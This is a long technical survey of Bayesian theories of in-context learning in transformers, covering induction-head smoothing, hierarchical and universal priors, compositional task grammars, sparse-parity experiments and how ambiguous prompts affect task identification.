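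An induction head is a circuit in a transformer that searches the context for an earlier match to the latest tokens and copies what came next. Earlier analyses treated it as counting exact matches. Counting works badly on short sequences because it gives zero probability to every continuation that has not yet occurred. N-gram models solve this by smoothing, which moves some probability to unseen continuations. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an induction head can do the same in two ways.

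The head can give partial weight to partial matches. In the simplest case, an earlier position whose context agrees with the current one in m places gets weight e^(β·m), and a token's forecast probability is the share of the total weight on positions where that token came next. If the context is two tokens long and each agreeing token multiplies the weight by 4, one full match counts as much as four half matches. A very large β recovers exact counting. This is close to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes the forecasts from longer and shorter contexts, except that here the mixing weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains.

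The head can also attend to a special token that begins every sequence, so attention to it adds the same constant to every count. Under the independent prior, adding a constant is the Bayes-optimal rule. If a context has occurred twice, followed by the same token each time, the rule gives that token a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 5) = 0.43.

Trained two-layer transformers, including standard ones, used both methods. Without the special token they relied on partial matches, and with it they came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor under the independent prior. Under the hierarchical prior they used partial matches even when the special token was available, and they beat every rule that adds a fixed constant. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older one, which fits the prior because only contexts with the same most recent token share a parent.

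The evidence is weaker for the hierarchical prior, because its optimal predictor has no simple formula and D'Angelo and colleagues compared the transformers only with add-a-constant rules. The transformers beat those rules, which shows that they use the shared parents but not how fully they use them.

### What shared structure is worth in bits

Feder and Urbanke computed the missing reference numerically for a different family of hierarchical priors. They trained transformers on sequences from random sources and compared the transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which they call informed Bayes. They measured losses in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

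In their simplest test, one network trained on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and another trained on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On 256 flips of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, the narrower prior saved the first network 2.293 bits in total compared with the second. The same comparison between the two Bayesian predictors gave a saving of 2.290 bits.

In the product source, each token stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. Each value has eight possibilities, so there are 64 tokens. A predictor that uses the pair structure has to learn two tables of 64 probabilities, while one that does not has to learn one table of 4,096. When each token stood for the same pair in every sequence, the regret of a two-layer transformer exceeded the optimum by at most 0.124 bits per token. A four-layer transformer with the same amount of training reduced this gap to 0.044 and 0.049 bits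 in two runs.

The problem is harder when the code that maps pairs to tokens changes with every sequence. Feder and Urbanke used 2 × 8 = 16 tokens for this version, which allows 259,459,200 distinct codes, and the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all of them. By the usual bound on regret, not knowing the code can cost it at most log₂ 259,459,200, or about 28 bits, over the whole sequence. The regret per token after 1,024 tokens was as follows:

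| Predictor | Regret in bits |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.0378 |
| Eight-layer transformer, two runs | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformer, two runs | 0.1430 and 0.1335 |

The two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that treats the 16 tokens as unrelated, so they apparently gained little from the pairs. Feder and Urbanke suggest that finding a hidden code takes more capacity because it requires the transition counts of the whole sequence, whereas a visible structure requires only the counts relevant to the current token. But the eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences and used a different training schedule, so their success cannot be credited to depth alone.

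The shared-base source is the closest to a hierarchical language model. Each sequence has its own base distribution over 64 tokens that follows Zipf's law. The probabilities after each token are a randomly reshaped copy of that base. A parameter L from 0 to 8 controls the reshaping, and at L = 0 every copy equals the base. Eight-layer networks with extra training stayed within 0.007 bits of the optimum at every tested length up to 64 tokens, and within 0.0052 bits at 256 and 1,024 tokens.

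The shared base helps most clearly when a token appears for the first time, because the sequence then contains no evidence about what follows it. At L = 1, after 64 tokens, the transformer predicted the next token 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess. When Feder and Urbanke trained a network on sources without an unknown shared base, its advantage over a uniform guess was less than 0.0005 bits. Token frequencies alone do not explain the result, since at L = 8 a predictor based on frequencies was 0.211 bits worse than the optimum, while the transformer was only 0.012 bits worse.

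Copying what followed an earlier occurrence, as an induction head does, also helped roughly when it should. Feder and Urbanke compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled sequences, which cannot learn to copy. At L = 3, after 64 tokens, using order reduced loss by 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 for the Bayesian predictor. At L = 0, where order contains no information, training on ordered sequences made the transformer's predictions slightly worse.

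### Data from outside the prior

A richer prior can still exclude the truth. Feder and Urbanke took networks trained on the product source with a fixed code and tested them on sequences whose 64 labels had been shuffled. The shuffled sequences still follow a Markov chain, but that chain no longer splits into two independent ones. A predictor whose prior contains only pairs of independent chains settles on the best-fitting pair, and its regret per token approaches

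H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

Here U and V are the two values as the old code decodes them, U′ and V′ are the next two values, and H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The difference is the information in the sequence that two separate chains cannot use.

For one class of sources, the formula predicted a regret of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's regret was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299, so most of the transformer's difference from the formula comes from the finite length of the sequences. The transformer was only 0.010 bits from the predictor it was supposed to imitate, and a longer prompt would not have reduced either regret much.

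Goddard and colleagues found the opposite with wide spherical caps, where transformers solved tasks to which their training prior gave zero density. The results probably differ because training rewarded different rules. A general method for linear regression still works outside the cap, but splitting tokens into independent pairs is the wrong method for shuffled labels. We therefore can't predict failure only from which tasks the prior excludes, because the network may have learned a rule that also solves some of them.

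Feder and Urbanke also tested changes of source within a sequence. Their networks were small, with at most 26 million parameters, and they caution that a matching loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior. They suggest that language models should also have a higher loss when a prompt does not match their training data, however long the prompt is, but they did not test this on text.

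### Inferring the prior from the context

In all these experiments, the prior is fixed by the end of training. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer to also infer the prior. Its input begins with 20 example datasets, each with its own regression vector drawn from a common prior, and ends with the dataset of interest. Changing the example datasets changes the prior without changing the weights.

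The training priors were Gaussians whose mean varied from one input to the next. On linear regression, the network closely matched a hierarchical Bayesian sampler that was given the form of the prior and inferred its mean from the same data. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the network pooled all 21 datasets as if they came from one task. On logistic regression, which has yes-or-no outputs, its predictions were much closer to those of a predictor given the true prior than to those of one that pooled the data.

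The network still depended on the range of priors used in training. One version was trained only on Student-t priors with ν = 20, which are nearly Gaussian. It handled tails as heavy as ν = 2.7 but did badly at ν = 1 and below, where the prior has no mean. Including heavier tails in training fixed this. The method therefore still relied on an assumption, now about which priors exist rather than which tasks exist.

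On real climate data, the extra datasets could improve the network's predictions or make them much worse. The network predicted air temperature at given places and times, and the extra datasets came from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, two extra datasets improved the average log loss on the following year from −2.00 to −2.31. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities, and lower is better.) When the network trained on the first half of 2019 and predicted the second half, two extra datasets worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13.

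The method suggests that in language, a long context could reveal which tasks are common for a particular website or user, as well as the current task. But Zhu and colleagues marked where each dataset began and which one was the target, and ordinary web text has no such markers.

### Universal priors

If the right prior is unknown, one option is to train on a prior broad enough to work whichever prior is right. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible for a classical problem in statistics. Suppose each of n hockey players has a hidden scoring rate between 0 and A, drawn from an unknown distribution, and scores a Poisson-distributed number of goals with that rate. The aim is to estimate every player's rate from the goal counts.

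Their training recipe is simple. For each training sequence, draw a small number of possible rates uniformly between 0 and A, give them random weights, and draw the players' rates from the resulting list. The number of possible rates on the list grows only like ln n/ln ln n. An ideal predictor trained on such lists has an excess squared error, compared with one that knows the true distribution, of at most

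C · (ln n)³ / (n · (ln ln n)²)

where C depends on A and on the exact length of the list. The bound holds for every distribution of rates between 0 and A, including continuous ones, and is within a factor of ln n of the best possible.

The proof uses the same idea as the bound on regret. The predictor does well if the training recipe gives enough probability to a neighbourhood of every possible distribution, a property that Cannella and colleagues call thickness. The posterior then concentrates near the true distribution as the players' goals come in. The theorem assumes that the transformer has learned the ideal predictor. The number of training sequences that Cannella and colleagues can prove sufficient for this grows faster than any power of n.

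In practice, much less training was enough. Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, had already trained networks with about 25,600 parameters on a mixture of random distributions, some drawn from a Dirichlet process. On kinds of distributions not used in training, their errors were comparable to those of the strongest classical method, and they ran almost 100 times faster.

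These results show that a toy prior can be useful for training even if it doesn't resemble the true distribution, since a network trained only on short random lists can do well on continuous distributions. But the proof only covers the case where each player has one unknown number, which lies in a known range, and the kind of noise is known. No comparable theorem exists for language, where it is unclear what space the tasks occupy and therefore what it would mean for a prior to put some probability near all of them.

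### Does a flexible prior predict anything?

Sceptics can object that a sufficiently flexible prior fits any data and so predicts little. This is true of the prior's support, since a Pitman–Yor process with a broad enough base distribution excludes almost nothing.

But a prior also determines how quickly a predictor learns, and a more flexible prior can slow learning. In the experiment with hidden codes, the Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs is more flexible because it can learn any Markov chain on 16 tokens. After 1,024 tokens, its regret was still more than three times that of the predictor restricted to pairs. The two priors lead to different predictions from the same data, and a trained network's predictions can match those from one prior, the other or neither. Feder and Urbanke could make such comparisons because they fixed the prior before they measured the network.

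The theorem on universal priors supports the sceptics in one respect. If many different priors lead to nearly the same estimates given enough data, a network's good performance does not show which prior it has learned. Only its errors on short contexts or unusual tasks can show that.

For language, the objection currently holds. The concentration, the discount and the base distribution over tasks are all free, and a theorist who chooses them after seeing a model's behaviour has explained very little. Even an exact count of the tasks in a corpus would not identify the right prior. A Dirichlet process with concentration 275 and a Pitman–Yor process with concentration 1 and discount 0.5 both produce about 2,255 tasks from a million documents. With four million documents, however, the Dirichlet process would produce about 2,640 tasks and the Pitman–Yor process about 4,510. Researchers could therefore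 fit both processes to one part of a corpus and test their predictions on the rest, perhaps starting with rules that a program can recognise, such as the templates behind word lists and tables.

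## What happens when tasks are built from smaller parts?

A Pitman–Yor process keeps producing new tasks, but it draws each one whole from its base distribution. Many real requests are new only because they combine familiar tasks. For example, a request to summarise a Korean contract in French and convert the amounts to euros combines summarising, translation and currency conversion, which are all familiar even if no web page shows them together.

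### Counting the combinations

If a task has five steps and each step is one of ten operations, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible tasks. If a corpus demonstrates 1,000 of them and a predictor's prior includes only those, each of the other 99,000 has probability zero, and no number of examples can raise it.

The same 1,000 tasks can be used to estimate a prior over the operations instead. In a random sample of that size, each operation fills each step about 100 times, which is enough to learn how often it occurs. If the ten operations are equally likely and the steps are independent, every combination has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. By the prior-mass bound, not knowing the task then adds at most ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, to the total log loss.

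For a task on the list, the bound under the list prior is lower, at ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The prior over operations therefore adds at most 4.6 nats of loss per sequence on the listed tasks, while on all the others its bound is 11.5 nats and the list prior's is infinite. If every training sequence comes from the 1,000 tasks, the list prior still gives slightly lower log loss, just as dMMSE gives lower loss than ridge regression.

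A combination's probability under the prior depends on how common its parts are. If the operations follow a 1/rank law, a task that repeats the most common operation five times has a negative log probability of 5.4 nats, while one that repeats the rarest five times has 16.9. Treating the steps as independent is a cruder assumption, because people combine some operations constantly and others never. It puts much of the prior's probability on sequences that nobody would want.

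### A grammar that generates tasks

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces independent steps with a grammar. Its compositional attribute grammar generates a document in two stages. First, an ordinary probabilistic grammar draws a tree by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols according to randomly chosen rules. Then a procedure called the yield turns the tree into text. It passes attributes such as "France" down the branches, so that a branch that writes a capital writes the one for that country. It can also run the same branch several times with different attributes, which produces a list.

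The description length D of a tree is its number of nodes. If the least likely rule of the grammar has probability e^(−ρ), a tree with D nodes has probability at least e^(−ρD). Tasks that need few nodes therefore have a high prior probability, and tasks that need more have a lower but still positive one.

The iteration complexity Rₙ is roughly the number of extra nodes needed to apply an operation to n different objects instead of one. It can be as low as 1 in a grammar with a loop rule. If list lengths follow a decaying power law, Rₙ grows like ln n.

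Theorem 1 concerns prompts that list inputs with their outputs, such as "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru". Suppose the predictor has to complete the list after each of n inputs. Averaged over the choice of inputs, its total number of wrong answers is at most

C · (Rₙ + D(φ))

where φ is the function from inputs to outputs and D(φ) is the number of nodes that express it. C depends on the grammar, the separator and the average length of documents, but not on φ, n or the number of objects in the world. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the average error rate goes to zero.

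In the countries-and-capitals example, the proof first constructs one tree that could have produced the whole prompt. A branch that produces a country, its capital and a separator needs at most D(capital) + 3 nodes. The loop adds Rₙ more nodes, and placing the list inside a document adds a constant number. If the tree has K nodes in total, its probability is at least e^(−ρK).

As in the prior-mass bound, the probability the predictor gives to the prompt is at least this tree's contribution. Hahn and Goyal average over the choice of countries, which removes the loss from predicting which countries appear. The total loss on the capitals is then at most ρK nats plus a constant. Whenever the predictor's top answer is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The number of errors is therefore at most the total loss divided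 by 0.69.

For example, if the total is 15 nats, the predictor makes at most 21 errors, and it would usually make far fewer. The main rival explanation is that the pairs are a coincidence. Each capital is then a random pick from, say, 10,000 words, which adds 9.2 nats. After two capitals, the total for coincidence is 18.4 nats, more than the 15 nats for a list of capitals. A rule that alternates between capitals and largest cities may fit the same prompt, but it needs a larger tree.

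Theorem 1 also covers tasks that no document demonstrates, as long as the grammar can express them. "The capital of the country where this person was born" needs only a few more nodes than "capital", and each node adds at most ρ nats. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, have the predictor choose from a fixed set of hidden Markov models. Hahn and Goyal point out that this earlier theory also assumes repetition, with similar text about different people appearing in one stretch.

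### Why a context-free grammar is not enough

A plain context-free grammar expands each branch independently, so it cannot in general make two branches produce the same arbitrary string. Repeating an operation requires another copy of its tree each time. The structured explanation therefore grows with every example, and an operation with five nodes takes 100 nodes for 20 examples. Under Hahn and Goyal's definition, Rₙ is infinite for such grammars, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

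A context-free grammar can contain a special rule for lists of capitals, and an ideal predictor could then learn from such lists. But every other function would need its own rule, so the tasks would again form a finite list.

Linguists have independent reasons to think that context-free grammars cannot fully describe human language. In "Anna ordered soup, Ben pasta and Carla fish", one verb applies to three pairs of words. Hahn and Goyal argue that the grammars linguists devised for such sentences can also express the repetition that the theorem requires.

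They also consider misleading documents, in which a list follows a rule up to its last entry and then ends with a random word. If a corpus contains many of these, the predictor always assigns some probability to the next entry breaking the pattern. That probability falls only like 1/n, so the total loss grows like ln n. Misleading text can therefore slow learning without preventing it. The example also shows that no general bound can leave out Rₙ.

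The theorem describes an ideal predictor with unlimited training data and capacity, so it does not establish that a transformer would learn the grammar. Hahn and Goyal's experiments with small transformers do, however, agree with its main predictions. The bound also depends on which operations count as basic. "Largest city" could be one basic operation or a combination of "city" and "population", and Hahn and Goyal leave this open for real concepts. Without a fixed list of basic operations, the theory cannot be used to determine which of two real tasks is harder.

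In one test, they fixed the inventory of basic operations to reversing, shifting and swapping the end letters. They gave text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, tasks built from these operations on random ten-letter strings. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose earlier for tasks with shorter logical definitions.

### Showing the intermediate results

A second theorem covers prompts that show an intermediate result before the answer, known as chain of thought. Each example might give a person, a country and a capital, as in "Pelé Brazil Brasília". The bound for each step depends on the description length of that step's function alone, averaged over possible functions for the other step. Without the country, the predictor has to identify the whole composed function at once. Giving the country after the capital does not help in this way, because the predictor must still produce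 the capital first.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, calculate how many training tasks are enough when every intermediate result is visible. A task in their theory has T steps, and each step uses one of D operations, so there are D^T tasks. They assume that the training tasks are independent, uniformly random draws from this family, with unlimited examples of each. Any two operations available at the same step must also produce distributions that differ by at least a fixed amount c. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.)

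Under these assumptions, they prove that some learner can identify every step of a new task with probability at least 98% after training on

n ≥ D · ln(100 · D · T)

tasks. It also needs 2 · ln(100 · T · n)/c² examples of the new task. With ten operations and five steps, 86 training tasks are enough for all 100,000. The learner only has to see every operation at every step. The chance that 86 random tasks all lack a particular operation at a particular step is 0.9⁸⁶, or about 1 in 8,600. Even over all 50 pairs of an operation and a step, the chance of a gap is below 1%.

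If the operations' frequencies followed a 1/rank law instead, the same argument would imply that about 250 tasks are needed, because the rarest operation would fill a given step only 3.4% of the time.

### The parity experiments

The learner in the theorem is a statistical procedure, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested separately whether transformers can do the same. Their main tasks were sparse parities. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k secret positions are 1. The secret positions define the task. If the input begins 1011 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the bits there are all 1, so the answer is 1. With chain of thought, the network also sees the running parity after each secret position, which is 1, 0, 1 in this example.

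With 10 bits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. Without the intermediate parities, transformers did only slightly better than chance on new tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on. Adding the parities made accuracy nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew.

With 15 bits, training on about 122 tasks gave more than 95% accuracy on new tasks, whether there were three secret positions or seven. Seven positions allow 6,435 tasks, so the network had trained on fewer than 2% of them. In smaller versions of the problem, Abedsoltan and colleagues could also read the secret position for each step from the network's activations with 91% to 100% accuracy, which suggests that the network identifies one part at a time.

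Each example in the prompt rules out about half of the wrong tasks, so an ideal predictor with all 6,435 tasks in its prior would rarely need more than 20 examples. Too little evidence in the prompt therefore doesn't explain why the network fails without intermediate parities. The intermediate parities probably matter more for training, because they let the network learn reusable parts.

The results extend to two other families of tasks. In one, each step was an addition or a multiplication, and a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of more than 33 million. In the other, the network translated a word through a chain of languages, such as English to French to German. The number of training tasks needed for translation grew in proportion to the number of steps, rather than logarithmically as in the theorem. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain.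 Their theory leaves out this effect because it assumes unlimited data.

### What to count instead of tasks

The transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues needed about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ regression tasks to learn a general rule, compared with 122 parity tasks here. The numbers are not directly comparable, since regression had noisy answers and a continuous range of possible tasks, but they do show that the same number of tasks can provide very different amounts of diversity. A parity task with seven steps trains the network on seven parts, each of which recurs in many other tasks.

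Abedsoltan and colleagues also deliberately left gaps in the set of training tasks, which had 10 bits and three secret positions. In one experiment, they excluded every task whose second secret position was bit 5. If the positions are in ascending order, as in their examples, this removes only 20 of the 120 tasks. Accuracy on the excluded tasks was 45.6%, about chance. In another, they excluded every task that used both bit 4 and bit 6, but kept tasks that used only one of them. Accuracy on the excluded tasks was 96.2%.

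A network trained on less than 2% of one family of tasks therefore generalised to the rest, while a network trained on about five sixths of another family failed on the remainder. Diversity depends on whether the training tasks include every part in every role, which requires less coverage than training on every combination. If an operation never appears at a given step in training, a prior over parts gives it zero probability there, and every task that uses it at that step is outside the prior's support.

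It also leaves open whether the network would eventually memorise its training tasks. A prior over the 122 training tasks saves at most 4.0 nats per prompt compared with a prior over all 6,435 parities. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, such a small saving would delay memorisation, but a list of 122 tasks is also easy to store.

### Executing a task outside the support

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) keeps the finite list of tasks and puts the composition outside the prior. The target task is not on the list, but a program can follow a plan that divides it into K steps, each of which is on the list. At each step, the program gives the model an instruction, N examples of that step and the current intermediate result. The model's answer becomes the input to the next step, and the model never has to identify the complete task.

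They bound the gap between the probability the model gives to the final answer and the correct probability by

Σₖ (βₖ · e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

with one term for each step. Here αₖ is the rate at which examples distinguish step k from rival tasks, βₖ covers influences that do not depend on the number of examples, and εₖ is the difference between the real model and the ideal predictor.

A single step with a small αₖ can dominate the sum. Suppose there are five steps, every βₖ is 1, and αₖ is 0.5 for four steps and 0.1 for the fifth. After 20 examples, each of the first four steps contributes about 0.00005 and the fifth contributes about 0.14. More examples shrink these terms but may not reduce εₖ. If εₖ is 0.01 at every step, the bound for a 100-step plan is at least 1, so it provides no guarantee.

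Tong and colleagues take the decomposition as given and study how to execute it, leaving aside how an agent would find it. This omits much of the difficulty, because the examples must also show the intermediate results, and whoever writes them must already know the parts. A predictor given only inputs and final answers would have to search the possible plans, which requires a prior over plans like Hahn and Goyal's.

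An experiment with Llama 3.2 3B illustrates why the plan matters. Tong and colleagues trained the model on six-digit addition, then gave it seven-digit addition as a new task. One plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step to combine the results, all of which the model had practised. A second plan required further seven-digit additions and did worse than asking for the answer directly. This supports the warning about weak steps, but it is a mild test of generalization because the model had received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the better plan.

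Tong and colleagues also consider familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", and a model may never have seen the word paired with that task. The instruction then has probability zero under the intended task, so Bayes' rule would exclude that task regardless of the examples. To avoid this, they assume that an instruction's effect on the odds between tasks extends smoothly from familiar instructions to new ones. The pretraining distribution does not determine this extension, so their guarantee holds only if the assumption does.

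Under this assumption, a misleading instruction that stays the same throughout the prompt counts only once. If it shifts the odds against the right task by 10 nats and each example shifts them back by 0.5 nats, 20 examples cancel it out. But if every example has its own misleading instruction worth 0.6 nats, adding examples worsens the odds. Tong and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model three-digit additions written with the wrong operator. When the sign was always ×, the model's confidence in the correct digits changed less and less as they added examples. When the sign varied between ×, / and −, its confidence still fluctuated even after many examples.

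### Where language models fail to combine skills

If a language model had a prior over the parts of tasks, examples of each part should help it do a task that combines them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that such examples made most of the 12 open models they tested worse at the combined task. In one task, an asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a # after them meant swapping their order. The prompts contained examples of each operation alone and of both together, followed by a query that required both.

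More examples of the combined task raised accuracy, but more examples of opposites or swapping alone lowered it. For Llama 13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the examples of each single operation increased from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and more examples of that operation made this error more common. They behaved as if the two operations and their combination were three unrelated tasks.

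Adding intermediate results to the examples of the combined task did not reliably help, because the models could still match the single operations to the wrong steps. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote each single-operation example as a combined example with one step marked as missing, which showed where each operation belonged.

Errors also grow with the number of parts. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports tests on simulated web tasks that combine familiar modules. As the number of modules rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 97% to 46%. If each module failed independently at the rate implied by the three-module scores, the eight-module scores would be about 65% and 92%, so most of the drop seems to come from combining the modules. The paper's proposed method raised the eight-module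 scores to 61% and 88%, close to those estimates.

Models have a similar limit on longer calculations. In controlled arithmetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the models almost never found a correct solution, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved these results, but the training had to use problems just beyond the models' existing range, which they could still solve occasionally.

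A model can fail a combined task because it can't do one of the steps or because it can't combine them. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by giving models the answers to the first few steps of a problem. In one example, the model must work out how much a woman earns from selling her leftover eggs. If it fails until it is told how many eggs are left, and then multiplies correctly, it can do the last step but not the subtraction and multiplication together. Across six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this help raised scores on all three benchmarks tested. Part of the rise may come from the extra chances to answer correctly, because *STaD* counted a problem as solved if any of its partly solved versions led to the right answer.

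The models had not learned some of the parts, and no prior over combinations can make up for that. When An and colleagues tested chronological ordering in isolation, the models put events in the correct order only 2% to 14% of the time.

Success on a test of composition is harder to interpret than failure, because the model may have already seen the tested combination in training. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) points out that these tests require combinations that are absent from the training data, which researchers can no longer guarantee for pretrained models. The recent failures come from GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, so they do not show how well the leading models of 2026 combine skills.

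One remedy is to keep each call to the model familiar. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model inside a harness, a program that controls the model's input. The harness stores a long text outside that input. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the answers.

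After reinforcement learning on short tasks only, this system could handle versions 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without the harness improved less on the long versions. When ordinary code could solve the task, a simpler harness also generalised well. The calls on separate pieces mattered most when each piece required a judgement about meaning, such as sorting questions by type. In that case, accuracy on individual pieces was similarly high in the short and long versions, as the step-by-step bound of Tong and colleagues requires.

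Here the model learned its decompositions in training instead of receiving them from a person. These decompositions also transferred between subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems. But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab chose test tasks that shared a decomposition with the training tasks, so their results do not show that the model can find a new kind of decomposition.

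## What if the examples fit more than one task?

A prior over combinations of operations covers far more tasks than a prior over a list of tasks, so more of its tasks fit any given prompt. The example "abba → abba" fits both copying and reversing, and adding more palindromes would never distinguish the two.

Most convergence results exclude this case by assumption. They require every wrong task to have a positive KL divergence from the true one, so that each new example is, on average, evidence against every wrong task. If the divergence is zero, the odds between the wrong task and the true one stay at their prior value.

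Recent theory still makes assumptions of this kind. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the work of Xie and colleagues, assumes that all the examples in a prompt share one best task and that the query calls for the same task. In its illustration, a list that pairs Tesla with "inventor", Newton with "mathematician" and Curie with "chemist" rules out "German" as the answer for Einstein.

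### Capital or largest city

A prompt lists France – Paris, Japan – Tokyo, Peru – Lima and Egypt – Cairo, then asks about Australia. In all four examples the capital is also the largest city. Suppose that lists of capitals are four times as common in the training text as lists of largest cities, and that both kinds of list choose their countries in the same way. The two rules then give every example the same probability, and the odds in favour of "capital" are

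4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4

If these are the only two tasks, the posterior predictive gives Canberra about 80% and Sydney about 20%, and a hundred more examples of the same kind would not change these probabilities.

One example on which the two rules disagree is enough to settle which one applies. Suppose that in such cases each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other rule's answer 0.01. If the odds start at 4 to 1 for "capital", "Turkey – Ankara" raises them to 396 to 1, while "Turkey – Istanbul" shifts them to about 25 to 1 for "largest city".

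The KL divergence between these two rules can be positive even though the prompt above contains no evidence to distinguish them. If the rules disagree on one country in six and the examples are a random sample of countries, each example provides 0.75 nats of evidence on average. But five in six examples provide none, and ten random countries have a 16% chance of including none on which the rules disagree. A user who has only capitals in mind also has little reason to check whether the examples exclude the other rule.

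### How far apart the tasks must be

Xie and colleagues compare the evidence inside an example with the distortion at its edges. For every rival θ, the KL divergences at the example's k tokens must add up to more than two error terms:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The first error term allows for examples that begin in an unusual way, and the second for the unnatural join at the delimiter. The divergence must therefore be greater than the sum of the error terms, not just greater than zero. If the error terms add up to 5 nats, a rival task with a divergence of only 3 nats per example may not be ruled out. Even when every rival meets the condition, the convergence theorem does not give the number of examples needed.

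A weaker result holds for rivals that fail the condition. The divergences of such a rival add up to at most the error terms, so with 5 nats of error they average at most 5/k nats per token over an example of k tokens, and the rival predicts nearly the same text as the true task. The excess error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k as the examples get longer. This result needs a further assumption, either that predictions change smoothly with θ at every token or that test inputs break off at a random point. Without it, the average divergence can be low even when the predicted answers differ greatly, as with the two rules about cities, which agree on every token except the answer.

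Wies and colleagues give a guarantee for a finite number of examples and allow for imperfect pretraining, but their conditions are stricter. Every task must have at least some fixed prior probability, which limits the prior to a finite list. Every task must also give every token a probability above a constant c₂ at every position. Their key lemma then requires each example to supply, on average, more than

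8 · ln(1/(c₁c₂))

nats of evidence against every rival, where c₁ measures how close successive passages are to independence. The main theorem omits the factor of 8, although its proof relies on the lemma.

Two tasks that differ only in a one-token answer cannot meet this condition. The true task gives a token a probability of at most 1 and the rival gives it more than c₂, so one token contributes less than ln(1/c₂) nats. The lemma therefore requires tasks that differ at nine or more tokens in each example, and the weaker version in the main theorem requires at least two. Since answers in the paper's set-up are a single token, the guarantee covers tasks with different kinds of input, such as film reviews and French sentences, but not tasks with the same kind of input, such as "capital" and "largest city".

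The main theorem also requires the best answer's probability to exceed every other answer's by at least 4(1 − c₁²). A difference in probability cannot exceed 1, so c₁ must be at least about 0.87, meaning that successive passages must be almost independent.

For tasks that meet these conditions, the number of examples must exceed

16 · T² · ln²(1/c₂) · ln(1/δ) / KL²

where T is the length of an example in tokens and δ is the permitted chance of failure. A second requirement grows without limit as the divergence approaches the threshold. With 20-token examples, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 100 nats of evidence per example and δ = 5%, the formula gives at least 224 examples. A single example with that much evidence would outweigh almost any prior, so the bound is very loose even where it applies.

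### Rivals that are almost the same

A rival with a small positive divergence does lose in the end, but slowly. Suppose the secret coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and one rival coin has the same prior probability. The average number of flips needed to reach odds of 99 to 1 depends on the rival:

| Rival's probability of heads | Evidence per flip (nats) | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
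| 0.5 | 0.19 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 179 |
| 0.79 | 0.0003 | about 15,000 |

The middle column also gives the extra loss per flip from using the rival's forecasts. The rivals that take longest to exclude therefore cause the least extra loss, as long as the query comes from the same distribution as the examples. This doesn't hold for the Australian query, because the rules agree on all four example countries but disagree on Australia.

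### Does simplicity break the tie?

Many people would settle a tie by choosing the simpler rule. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that next-token training gives networks a similar preference. Their argument starts from data compression. An efficient code spends −log₂ q bits on a token that the network predicted with probability q. If sender and receiver run the same network, they can transmit a sequence one token at a time, with a total length of

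L = Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁…xᵢ)

This method is called prequential coding, and L is the training loss in bits. The length of the shortest program that outputs the data D, written K(D), sets a limit on how far any code can compress them. For a large dataset that comes from a distribution p, the shortest description has two parts, the complexity of p and the bits needed for whatever p leaves unpredictable:

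K(D) = K(p) − log₂ p(D)

A network with a low total loss must come close to this short description, so it has to find rules that are simple and accurate. A learner can also pick up simple rules from fewer examples, which lowers the loss earlier in the sequence.

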